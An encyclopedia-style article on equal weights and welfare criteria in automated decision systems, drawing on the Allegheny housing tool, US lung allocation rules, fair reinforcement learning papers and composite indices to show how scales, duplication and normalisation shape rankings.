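# Impartiality among objectives in automated decision systems: equal weights and the choice of welfare criterion

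## What are objectives, weights and welfare criteria?

Automated decision systems rank options, often because a resource is scarce. Software ranks patients for donated lungs in the United States and homeless households for supported housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Such systems usually serve several aims. A housing department may want to keep people off the street, out of jail and out of hospital, but the applicant at greatest risk of one bad outcome is often not the one at greatest risk of another. The designers therefore have to decide, openly or not, how much each aim counts. Impartiality among objectives is the idea that a system should favour none of its aims over the others. Designers usually implement it through some kind of symmetry, such as giving every aim the same weight. The effect of that symmetry depends on how the system turns measurements into a ranking.

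### From measurements to a ranking

An *objective* is one of the things that designers want a system to improve. It may be the welfare of a person or group, or a quantity such as patient survival or low cost. For each objective the system starts from a raw measurement, say days of survival, and a *rating scale* turns the measurement into a score. The scores that one option achieves, listed in a fixed order, form its *outcome vector*, u = (u₁, …, uₙ). A *welfare criterion*, also known as a welfare function, turns this list into a single number W(u), and the system ranks the options by that number. A common criterion is the weighted sum

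W(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the *weight* wᵢ is the amount that one unit of score on objective i adds to the total.

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) illustrates the scheme with a hospital that cannot afford to treat everyone. Patient i can expect aᵢ quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for poor health) without treatment and aᵢ + bᵢ with it. Treating patient i costs cᵢ, and the hospital has a budget of B. Each set of patients the hospital can afford to treat is an option, and its outcome vector lists the quality-adjusted life years each patient would then have. The effects of treatment, its costs and the budget determine which vectors are possible, but the hospital needs a W to determine which one is best.

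Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Housing Assessment to rank applicants for housing since August 2020. The county needs some ranking because in 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 eligible households and only about 800 housing units became available, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Four statistical models use county records to predict whether an applicant who stays unhoused for the next twelve months will have a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or a further episode of homelessness. The department treats these events as indicators of harm. The final number determines each applicant's rank, and a member of staff remains responsible for each referral.

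The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a methodology report on the latest update, gives the arithmetic. Each model produces a risk score of up to 20. On jail, mental health and emergency visits, a score of 20 earns 5 points and a score between 5 and 9 earns 1 point. On homelessness, the same scores earn 15 and 3 points. The system adds the points and converts the sum into a final score from 1 to 10. An applicant who scores 20 on jail and between 5 and 9 on everything else gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 10 points before conversion. If the 20 is on homelessness instead, the total is 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 18.

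### Where value judgments enter

Statisticians can check how well each of the four models predicts, but these checks can't determine which events the county should predict, how it should score them, how much each should count or how to combine them.

The list of objectives comes first. Before the update, the housing tool predicted only three events, and homelessness was not among them. The old tool was close to useless at finding the people who would be homeless again: given one applicant who would and one who would not, it ranked them correctly about 54% of the time, where tossing a coin gives 50%. The department added homelessness to the list, citing evidence that the housing programmes prevent it. Among single applicants with the top score of 10, the share of women then fell from 30% to 23%. Among families with scores of 7 to 10, the share with a woman at the head fell from 83% to 71%.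 The update also brought in new training data, so the added objective may not account for the whole change, but the department thinks it the likely cause, since 38% of the men and 26% of the women face homelessness within a year. The department had a reason for the new objective that was unrelated to gender, and places moved from women to men all the same. (Its own summary is that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources, which is itself a judgment about what counts as substantial.)

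A concern left off the list can still be addressed separately. The tool does not predict domestic violence, but staff ask about it and refer victims to specialised programmes with dedicated beds. This keeps domestic violence out of the formula's trade-offs. Whether that helps or harms victims depends on the number of dedicated beds.

Scoring also involves choices, although it looks more technical. The Allegheny tool counts four emergency visits in a year as an event, but not three. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, faced the same kind of choice when its lung committee designed a points system. The committee chose all-or-nothing scales for children and for people who had once donated an organ, so a patient just past the age limit gets none of the points for childhood. Alcorn (2020), in *Update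 on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, a paper written for that committee, describes the weight of a broad goal as "values laden" and the priority for a particular blood type or height as "data driven". This separation is a little too neat, because Alcorn also reports that the committee had to discuss whether points for blood type were meant to improve survival after a transplant or make access to one fairer. The committee had to settle on access before it could use data on the supply of compatible donors to work out how many points each blood type should get.

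Weights are the most visible of the four choices when they are published. In the Allegheny tool, homelessness contributes 50% of the score (15 of 30 possible points) and each of the other three events contributes one-sixth (5 of 30). The VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire the county used earlier, also had a weight for each answer, set by its vendor. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), little information existed on how the vendor had set them. The Centre built the replacement, so it had an interest in the comparison, but a county that cannot find out where its weights came from will find it hard to defend them.

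The designer also chooses a formula for combining the scores. The Allegheny tool adds them, so a high score on one count can make up for a low score on another, point for point. A designer could instead multiply the scores (the product criterion), look only at the lowest one (the minimum criterion), or give the largest weight to whichever score is lowest (the generalised Gini criterion). Chen and Hooker observe that researchers often choose the equity criterion in their papers ad hoc.

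### Systems with no stated weights

A designer who writes down no weights still decides how much each objective counts. The rules that the United States used for donor lungs in 2018 had no weight for distance, but they sorted patients into zones around the donor's hospital. The first zone reached out to 250 nautical miles, and everyone in a nearer zone ranked ahead of everyone in a farther one. Within a zone, the rules sorted patients by age bracket and blood type, and then by the lung allocation score, a measure of medical priority from 0 to 100. A patient 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90 therefore ranked below a patient 200 nautical miles away with a score of 50.

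In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) worked out the weights such rules imply. They took 6,466 ranked lists that the matching software had produced for adult donors in 2018, each with about 400 patients, and looked for the weighted sum that most closely reproduced the order. In the best fit, each point of medical priority adds 0.040 to a patient's total and each nautical mile from the donor subtracts 0.007, so being about 143 nautical miles closer counts as much as 25 extra points of medical priority.

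These are averages over a rule that had no constant rate of exchange. Within a zone an extra mile made no difference, but a mile that crossed the boundary outweighed any difference in medical need. The fitted sum agrees closely with the real rankings, but it reverses some pairs, including the one just described, where it gives the patient at 251 miles a score of 2.851 and the patient at 200 miles 1.608.

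The lung committee had a similar analysis when it designed the new system. The OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* reports that distance made up 81% of the combined weight of all the factors, urgency on the waiting list 7% and survival after the transplant 3%. Percentages like these depend on the range of values each factor covers. Stewart and colleagues measured a factor's importance by the gap between its best and worst values, and their distances ran from zero to more than 4,400 miles. Over a narrower range, the share for distance would be smaller. An objective's *effective weight* is the influence it really has on the ranking, which can differ from its stated weight and can exist even when no weight is stated.

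Hidden weights also occur in software that learns. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its complete rule for acting is called its policy. With several objectives, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the sum of these lists over time is the policy's outcome vector. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to get a single reward, which is to add the components. This gives every component a weight of one without anyone having to enter it, and the component's resulting influence depends on the units of its reward.

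### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

Researchers who want learning systems to be fair have borrowed three conditions on the welfare criterion from economics. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) gives a short early statement of them. Weng notes that an objective can be either a criterion, such as power consumption, or the welfare of one user, and uses the second meaning when discussing fairness.

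In a hypothetical example, a housing-support system must choose among three options, which bring different benefits to three groups of applicants. The groups are of equal size, and the benefits are on a common scale.

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

*Efficiency* requires a criterion to give a higher value to an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) expresses this through Pareto dominance: u dominates v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i and uᵢ > vᵢ for at least one. An efficient criterion would reject a fourth option with benefits (5, 5, 4), because C is better for group 3 and no worse for the others. Efficiency does not rank A, B and C against each other,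 because none of them dominates another. A gives groups 1 and 2 more than B does but gives group 3 less, and the same is true of A compared with C and of B compared with C.

This situation is common. Weng points out that the number of undominated options can grow exponentially with the size of a problem, while an autonomous system has to carry out exactly one. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, equate the choice among undominated options with the question of fairness. On their view, a designer who stops at efficiency has not addressed the question in dispute.

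A ranks first by plain total, with 21, ahead of B with 17 and C with 15. Adding up the benefits relies on *interpersonal comparability*, the assumption that one person's gain can be measured on the same scale as another's.

*Impartiality*, or symmetry, requires that W(u) stay the same when the entries of u are reordered. The vectors (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10) must all get the same value, regardless of which group gets 1. The unweighted sum satisfies this condition because the order of addition doesn't matter. The literature usually describes impartiality as equal treatment of equals, which leaves open who or what is equal. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) explicitly assume impartiality because they take all the objectives to be equal.

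*Equity* is the transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. It says that moving some benefit from a better-off position to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must count as an improvement. If the system could change option A from (10, 10, 1) to (8, 10, 3) by moving 2 units from group 1 to group 3, an equitable criterion would have to prefer the second distribution. The plain total fails this test because it is 21 in both cases. In the inference-time paper, Siddique and colleagues give this failure as their reason for turning to criteria that are not simple sums. Chen and Hooker use a weaker form of the principle, which requires only that such a transfer not make things worse, and the plain total satisfies it.

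## Does impartiality among people carry over to objectives?

The usual reason for treating every entry of an outcome vector alike is that every person matters equally. That reason applies when each entry is one person's welfare, but treating survival, cost and speed alike needs a further argument, which technical papers often omit.

### Four kinds of impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, last revised September 2026) builds on a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. He calls an agent impartial towards a group in a certain respect if the agent's actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. Calling someone impartial is therefore incomplete without saying towards whom and in what respect. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may be impartial between her children, by giving each the same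 care, and between the candidates, by looking only at merit. These are different practices, and neither stops her from caring more for her own children than for other people's.

For automated systems, it helps to distinguish at least four kinds of impartiality. The first, *impartiality between persons*, means that a given level of welfare counts the same whoever has it. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) states the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This is the symmetry condition on W(u), with one person in each position.

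*Impartiality between options* means judging options only by the features that are supposed to count. For example, someone who picks an accountant on her friends' recommendations may ignore the candidates' age, gender and schooling. She may be thinking purely of her own interests, so this kind of impartiality need not be moral. Any system that ranks options by W(u) is impartial in this sense, because it gives the same value to two options with the same outcome vector. It would do so even if the designer gave cost a weight of 99 and survival a weight of 1.

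*Impartiality between criteria* means that swapping the scores for two criteria, such as survival and cost, does not change the overall value. A sum with equal weights has this property.

*Impartiality between conceptions of the good* is neutrality among people's differing views of what is worthwhile. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted the basic rules of a society to be neutral in this way. Equal weights on criteria aren't, because they favour the view that survival and cost matter equally over, for example, the view that survival matters ten times as much. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint about Rawls's own theory, arguing that its supposedly neutral starting point favours an individualistic view of the good life.

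### Why people should count equally

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one individual's good is "of no more importance", from the point of view of the universe, than any other's. Nagel accepts this but doubts that it should govern everything a person does, since each of us has our own life to lead. This doubt has less force when applied to a housing department or an organ network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even common-sense morality, which lets parents favour their children, expects judges and representatives of public institutions to be impartial.

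The economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into an argument about how to combine people's welfare. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. To judge the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, Harsanyi asks us to imagine a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking on either person's place and tastes. The observer faces a 50% chance of getting an apple as Ann and a 50% chance of getting a strawberry as Bob. On the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the observer values this gamble by multiplying the utility of each result by its probability and adding the products. If Ann's utility is a and Bob's is s, the gamble is worth 0.5a + 0.5s. The probabilities are the same for every division of the fruit, so the observer prefers the division with the largest a + s. With n people, each person's utility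 gets a weight of 1/n.

Critics dispute several of the premises. According to *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model*, these include the equal probabilities and the assumption that different observers would have the same preferences about whose place to take.

Rawls also asks what people would choose if they did not know who they were. In his *original position*, the parties to a social contract know general facts about history and the world but not their own identity, prospects or conception of the good, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls argues that they would secure as much liberty as possible for all and then allow only those inequalities that benefit the worst off. His principles differ greatly from Harsanyi's sum, though both men start from the idea that no person's position is special.

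Both arguments rely on putting oneself in somebody's place. An observer can imagine being Ann with an apple, but cannot imagine being low cost. Rawls's main complaint against utilitarianism also concerns people. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* recounts his view that utilitarianism applies "the principle of rational choice for one man" to a whole society. One person may sensibly accept a dull journey because it is cheap, since the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. When the loss falls on somebody else, the trade needs a different defence. The case for equity, the principle that favours moving benefit to whoever has less, therefore weakens when the positions are the price, speed and comfort of a single traveller's journey, because a low score for comfort does not represent a person who is badly off.

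### How users became objectives

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues assumed that all objectives are equal while studying how to distribute rewards among a fixed set of users. They stated impartiality as the principle that users with identical characteristics should get similar treatment, so the assumption was fairly mild.

Siddique and colleagues stretch impartiality further in their later work on Pareto-optimal policies. They write that a system should treat individuals with similar characteristics similarly, "i.e." that the value of a solution should not depend on the order of its entries. But the principle about individuals applies only to those who are alike, while the formula applies to any entries a designer chooses. Moving from the principle to the formula requires assuming that the entries are alike in every way that matters, and the paper's three test problems cast some doubt on that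 assumption.

One problem concerns sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish that the otters eat. A manager can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poachers, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. Both species are endangered, which may be the reason for treating them equally. But the scores are population densities, and symmetry requires that swapping the two densities leave the value unchanged. The same density could be healthy for a predator and close to collapse for its prey. Symmetry would be easier to defend if the scores measured each species' density relative to what it needs to survive.

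In another problem, an online store sells seven products, and the software chooses which one to advertise to a visitor. Each product has its own entry in the reward, and the system earns 1 on that entry when it advertises the product and the product then sells. The paper describes fairness in one place as balance in how often each advertisement appears and in another as balance in sales. Products have no welfare, so neither kind of balance benefits them. If seven independent traders shared the site, each could claim a fair chance at the customers, and the traders would be the ones treated equally. With a single owner, it is hard to say who would have a grievance if one product sold badly.

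In the remaining problem, a simulated agent collects gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid. The paper values gold and gems at 1 and stones at 0.4, so the three are not equals, yet it defines fairness as collecting them equitably "despite their differing values". If the score is the value collected, equal scores require 25 stones for every 10 pieces of gold and 10 gems, so more than half of the items collected are stones, the least valuable kind. If the score is the number of items collected, the lower value of stones has no effect on the balance.

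These are test problems for algorithms, and no one is wronged if there are too few stones. But the same formula would work equally well on a hospital's list of aims, and it includes no check on whether the aims are alike.

### Objectives that cover different numbers of people

Suppose a bus-routing program has two objectives, the average welfare of 900 people in a town and the average welfare of 100 people in a village. A one-unit gain for one person raises the average by 1/900 in the town and by 1/100 in the village, so equal weights on the two objectives give each villager nine times the weight of each townsperson. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people, would have a 90% chance of living in the town and would weight the town's average by 0.9 and the village's by 0.1.

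The problem disappears if the scores are totals, because a gain of one unit in either place then adds one to the sum. It can return if a designer rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling divides each total by its range, which has much the same effect as averaging if the possible gain per person is similar in the two places.

The philosopher John Taurek argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others should toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance. On that view, the 900 would not automatically outweigh the 100. But Taurek's reason was that different people's goods do not add up to a total, so it cannot support a weighted sum with any weights. A designer could also favour the village because its people are poorer or have worse transport. That would be a reason for some extra weight, but it would be a coincidence if the right amount were exactly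 nine times.

The same arithmetic can make two attractive ideas of fairness conflict. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists for organs. Patients and organs arrive at random, patients may drop out before getting a transplant, and an organ is wasted if no compatible patient is waiting. Merging the lists can always help every region, because an organ that would have been wasted in one can go to a patient in another, but whether it does depends on the priority rule.

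In Okada's example, Region 1 has one organ and two new patients per unit of time, one of whom would gain 2 from a transplant and the other 1. Region 2 has 0.2 organs and six new patients, five of whom would gain 2. If every patient counts equally, an organ goes to whichever compatible patient would gain most, in either region. Many of Region 1's organs then go to Region 2, and Region 1's patients do worse on average than if the regions did not share organs, even if every tie is broken in their favor.

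Suppose instead that each region's average counts equally. Okada's priority formula then divides a patient's gain by the number of patients arriving in their region. A patient who would gain 2 scores 2/2 = 1 in Region 1 and 2/6 ≈ 0.33 in Region 2. A patient who would gain 1 scores 1/2 = 0.5 in Region 1 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17 in Region 2. So a patient in Region 1 who would gain 1 goes ahead of a patient in Region 2 who would gain 2. Okada's formulas give the following results for this example.

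| Rule | Average gain per patient, Region 1 | Average gain per patient, Region 2 | Total gain per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.46 |
| Merged, patients count equally, ties go to Region 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 2.36 |
| Merged, regions count equally | 0.60 | 0.14 | 2.07 |

Here, equal weights for the regions leave both better off than separate lists do, but the total is about an eighth lower than it would be with equal weights for patients. They also give a gain to someone in Region 2 a third of the weight of the same gain to someone in Region 1. Region 1 can reply that if it stands to lose, it will keep its organs, and then everyone does worse. In response, Okada proposes maximising total welfare on the condition that no region does worse than it would alone. But the argument is about keeping regions in the scheme, and it doesn't establish that regions are moral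 equals in the way that patients are. The model is also simplified, since it assumes a single type of organ and the same chance of compatibility for every patient.

### One concern listed twice

A clerk can find and delete a duplicate entry for a person in a database, but objectives are harder to count. Suppose a hospital scores two programmes on survival and low cost. Programme X gets 8 and 4, and programme Y gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, Y wins by 13 to 12. The hospital then replaces survival with two objectives, survival at one year and survival at five years, and each programme gets its old survival score on both. Now X wins by 20 to 18, although the objectives are still weighted equally.

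In general, each of n equally weighted concerns has 1/n of the total weight, and listing one twice raises its share to 2/(n + 1). With two concerns, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. Duplication can also change the ranking under the product criterion. Y scores higher on the original list, by 40 to 32, but X scores higher once the duplicate is added, by 256 to 200. Duplication does not affect the minimum criterion, because repeating a number cannot change which number is lowest.

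Duplicate objectives can be merged, but someone has to decide which ones are duplicates. Survival at one year and survival at five years overlap, yet a programme could improve one and not the other. In the Allegheny housing tool, a psychiatric crisis that begins in an emergency room and leads to a hospital admission can contribute to two of the four events that the county predicts. The designers have to decide whether this is two harms or one harm that appears in two sets of records. A correlation between the events would not settle the question, since two correlated harms can each matter separately. Equal weighting is not well defined until the designers have decided how finely to divide their objectives.

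### Means and rights

Some objectives are included only because they help achieve other objectives. A hospital may want low costs because the money it saves can treat more patients. The right weight for cost then depends on how much health the money would buy, and it need not equal the weight for health. A fixed, equal weight would also lead the hospital to keep cutting costs after the savings had stopped helping anyone.

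In an appendix, Siddique and colleagues call the reintroduction of otters essential for maintaining the abalone population, even though too many otters could wipe the abalone out. Otters are endangered, so they presumably matter for their own sake as well as for their effect on the abalone. But any benefit to the abalone is already included in the abalone's score, so it should not also raise the weight on otters.

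Rights raise a different difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an innocent person whom the authorities frame for the sake of the greater good. The victim's interests counted the same as everyone else's, but the victim can still complain that nobody properly considered their rights. Similarly, if non-discrimination is one of a system's five equally weighted objectives, a large enough gain in speed would outweigh some discrimination. If the weight on non-discrimination were doubled, a larger gain in speed would be needed, but discrimination would still not be ruled out.

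Some utilitarians would accept that. John Stuart Mill held that rules of justice have their authority because they serve people's interests, and some of his successors allow exceptions when enough is at stake. A designer who agrees with them could include a right in the sum, weighted by how much harm its violation does, while one who disagrees would make it a constraint. Neither designer has any reason to give the right the same weight as speed.

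### What can be said for symmetry among objectives

Treating objectives alike may still be justified in particular cases, because objectives often represent people with claims. If each objective is the welfare of one person, or the average welfare of one of several equally large groups, the arguments of Sidgwick and Harsanyi still apply. Even a criterion such as low cost may represent people, such as the patients the hospital could treat with the savings. The designer then has to say who these people are and how many there are, which raises the question of numbers again.

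Treating objectives symmetrically does not help people whose interests none of the objectives represent. The economist Amartya Sen calls impartiality *closed* when it extends only to the members of a fixed group, and *open* when it also considers outsiders' viewpoints. Symmetry among objectives is closed in this sense because it protects only the people the designers thought to include.

Symmetry can also guard against favouritism. A designer who has to weight all objectives equally cannot quietly raise the weight of the one that suits an employer or a political ally. This is a real advantage when someone has a bad reason for wanting unequal weights and there is no good reason for them. But impartiality can also lead to the wrong decision. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons will get an heirloom, having already promised it to one of them. The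 toss is impartial but wrong because it ignores the promise. Equal weights have the same defect when there are known reasons for ranking one aim above another. They also don't fully prevent favouritism, because a designer who cannot change the weights can still list a favourite concern twice.

Much of the protection is available without equal weights. The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes treating people impartially from applying a rule impartially, which means following the rule's own distinctions without letting favouritism override them. The Allegheny tool gives homelessness three times the weight of a jail booking, but it can still apply that formula the same way to every applicant. An applicant might object to the formula, but could not say that the county had changed it to suit someone else.

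Some systems break the symmetry on purpose. The generalised Gini criterion attaches weights to ranks rather than to particular objectives, so the weights can't give otters priority over abalone, or one user priority over the rest. According to Siddique and colleagues, *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Preferential Treatment* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) develops a variant that gives some users preferential treatment and treats all the others equally. The designer has to know the preferential weights in advance, so the reasons for putting certain users first must come from outside the algorithm.

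## What does giving every objective the same weight do?

Designers who give every objective a weight of one still haven't decided how much each objective counts. That also depends on the units in which each objective is measured, just as a buyer learns little from a price of three dollars without knowing whether it is for a gram or a kilo.

In the earlier housing example, the three groups' benefits were (10, 10, 1) under option A, (7, 6, 4) under B and (5, 5, 5) under C, and A had the highest total. Suppose a clerk records the third group's benefits in units a tenth the size. That group's scores become 10, 40 and 50, the totals become 30, 53 and 60, and the system chooses C, even though all the weights are still one and each option would do the same for every applicant as before.

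The ranking depends on each weight multiplied by the number of points that a unit of benefit earns, so a designer can keep the stated weights equal and still get the effect of almost any others by changing the point scales. For example, the Allegheny housing tool can be described as giving homelessness three times the weight of a jail booking, or as giving all four events the same weight but rating homelessness on a scale that runs to 15 points instead of 5. Both descriptions give the same ranking of applicants.

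Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, work out the general rule for the indices that economists use to compare living standards. In a weighted sum, the amount of objective 2 that exactly makes up for one unit of objective 1 is

(w₁ / w₂) × (s₁ / s₂),

where s is the slope of the rating scale, meaning the points of score that one more unit of the raw measurement brings. The weights alone give the rate of exchange only if the two slopes are equal.

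### Putting scores on a common scale

The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts every objective to a common scale before the system adds the scores. The most familiar method scales each objective from 0 to 1. The designer subtracts the objective's lowest score from each option's score, then divides by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Group 1's benefits run from 5 to 10, so B's 7 becomes (7 − 5)/5 = 0.4. Scaling the other groups' benefits in the same way gives totals of 2 for A, 1.35 for B and 1 for C.

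The clerk's choice of unit no longer affects the result, but the method introduces its own exchange rate between groups. It counts a rise from worst to best as equal in every group. That rise is 5 units for group 1 and 4 for group 3, so a unit of benefit to group 3 counts 1.25 times as much as a unit to group 1, and nobody gave a reason for that ratio.

The rate also changes with the list of options. Suppose someone adds option D, with benefits of 0, 0 and 1. D is worse than A for groups 1 and 2 and no better for group 3, so nobody would choose it. But it stretches the range for groups 1 and 2 from 5 units to 10, which halves the value of each unit for those groups. The totals become 2 for A, 2.05 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. A contractor who hoped to run B could arrange this by submitting D as another bid. The designer can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but must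 then decide where to put them.

Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, is less sensitive to a single extreme option. A stays ahead when D is added, but B overtakes it with four such useless options. The method makes a typical difference on one objective count as much as a typical difference on another, even if one is trivial and the other is a matter of life and death.

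A third method expresses each score as a share of the best attainable score. Adding a useless option doesn't change the shares, because it isn't the best on any objective, but adding a lopsided option can. Suppose option E brings 25 to group 1 and nothing to anyone else. E comes last with a total of 1, but it raises the best attainable score for group 1, which changes the choice from A to C. Shares also depend on where the scale starts, so its zero must be meaningful. If a 45-year-old patient lives 5 years after an operation and the best attainable is 10, the share is 5/10, or 50%. If the scale counts age at death instead, the share for the same outcome is 50/55, or 91%.

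| Scaling, with equal weights | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 21 | 17 | 15 | A |
| Group 3 in units a tenth the size | 30 | 53 | 60 | C |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1.35 | 1 | A |
| 0 to 1, with D on the list | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | B |
| Divided by standard deviation | 8.23 | 6.97 | 6.28 | A |
| Divided by standard deviation, with four copies of D | 5.44 | 5.47 | 5.32 | B |
| Share of the best attainable | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.00 | A |
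| Share of the best attainable, with E on the list | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.70 | C |

*Swing weighting* takes the range into account directly. The decision makers imagine an option that is worst on every objective and say which one they would most like to raise from worst to best. They give that swing 100 points and rate the other swings against it. The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls comparing swings the critical element of the method, since it reflects both a criterion's importance and the difference between the best and worst options. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics often set weights by importance alone. If the options differ by two days of survival and by millions of dollars, the swing in cost may deserve the larger weight, even though most people would say that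 survival matters more than cost. Public authorities in the European Union generally have to announce the weights of their award criteria before bids arrive, and so before they know how large the swings will be.

If the housing department thinks a unit of benefit matters equally in every group, the swings among A, B and C are worth 5, 5 and 4, and A comes first. Adding D increases the first two swings to 10, but the department revises its weights and A stays first. Swing weighting can therefore fix the problem with D, but it does so by asking people what the swings are worth. A department that thinks raising group 3 from 1 to 5 is worth twice as much as raising either other group from 5 to 10 would give B 2.1 points and A and C 2 each. The weights would be equal only if the department valued all the swings equally.

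### Equal weights and unequal influence

Objectives with the same scale and the same weight can still differ greatly in their effective weight, or influence on the total. Suppose a hospital scores its options from 0 to 100 on survival and on low cost. The standard deviation is 20 for the survival scores and 5 for the cost scores, and the two are unrelated. The variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) is then 20² + 5² = 425, and survival accounts for 400 of that, or 94%. If every option had the same cost, cost would have no influence at any weight. The 81% for distance under the old lung rules also measured influence.

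Correlation between objectives matters too. For a weighted sum the variance of the total is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ,

where σ is an objective's standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between two objectives, and the second sum runs over every pair. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an objective's importance by its "main effect", roughly the share of the variance in the total that one could predict from that objective alone. Take three objectives with equal weights and equal spread, and let the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third. If the relationships are linear, the main effect is 70% for each of the first two and 22% for the third. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the first two objectives carry much of the same information.)

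Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indices, including two well-known university league tables, and found that declared importance and main effect were often very different. Changing the weights often could not make the two match. The three-objective example suggests why. If the designer cuts the first objective's weight to zero, its main effect is still 32%, because it is correlated with the second. This is also a reason for caution about the measure, since an objective with no weight can predict the ranking even though changing an option's score on it would not change that option's rank.

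"Equal weights" can therefore mean equal rates of exchange or equal influence on the ranking, and a designer usually can't have both. For a system that has to choose, the rate of exchange seems more important, because it determines how large a loss on one objective the system will accept for a gain on another. Influence is more useful as a check. If cost accounts for 94% of the ranking, the designer should ask whether the options really differ that much in ways that matter.

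*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a benchmark that compares a computer planner with two simulated markets. The benchmark adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, corruption, price volatility and administrative cost. To allow for disagreement about values, the program draws 25 sets of weights at random, with equal expected weights apart from a boost for essential needs and rights. The planner did best under every set. But random weights don't correct for arbitrary scales. Fernández Salguero points out that a component ranging from 0 to 1 will dominate one that varies within a narrow interval, even if their expected weights are equal. In a simulated fuel shortage, unmet essential demand was 0.08 under the planner and 0.78 under the ordinary market. At a weight of one-eleventh, that difference alone would account for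 about a third of the gap in total loss. Rights violations could not count against the planner at any weight, because the program fixes them at zero. The comparison also has problems unrelated to scaling, such as the lack of any firm in about 40% of the market's sectors in a typical simulated world, so better scales might not have changed the winner.

### What indices of well-being do with equal weights

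Economists and statisticians have dealt with these difficulties for decades in *composite indices*, which combine several measures of, say, a country's well-being into one number. Most of these indices use equal weights, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual. The handbook warns that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'" and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing the weights.

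The handbook also warns against double counting, which is what happened when the hospital listed survival twice, but says that correlation alone can't prove it. In an index of how ready businesses were for electronic commerce, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but the handbook leaves open whether they measured the same thing. It recommends that designers of such indices state their aims, show their choices and test how much the results depend on those choices.

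Decancq and Lugo are more critical of equal weighting. They point out that it gives equal weight only to the listed dimensions and zero weight to all others. They also quote the economists Chowdhury and Squire, who call it "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". They themselves object that equal weights, together with the rating scales, always imply particular trade-offs, which the designer should state and defend.

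The Human Development Index, with which the United Nations Development Programme ranks countries, shows how strange the trade-offs can be. It puts life expectancy, education and the logarithm of income per head on scales from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Until 2010 the programme averaged the three scores. It then began to multiply them and take the cube root, so that a high score on one could no longer make up for a low score on another at a constant rate. Under the new formula, the extra income per head that makes up for losing a year of life expectancy is approximately

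y × ln(y / y₀) / (L − L₀),

where y is income per head, L is life expectancy, and y₀ and L₀ are the bottom ends of their scales. The equal weights have cancelled out, and the choice of y₀ and L₀ has a large effect on the answer.

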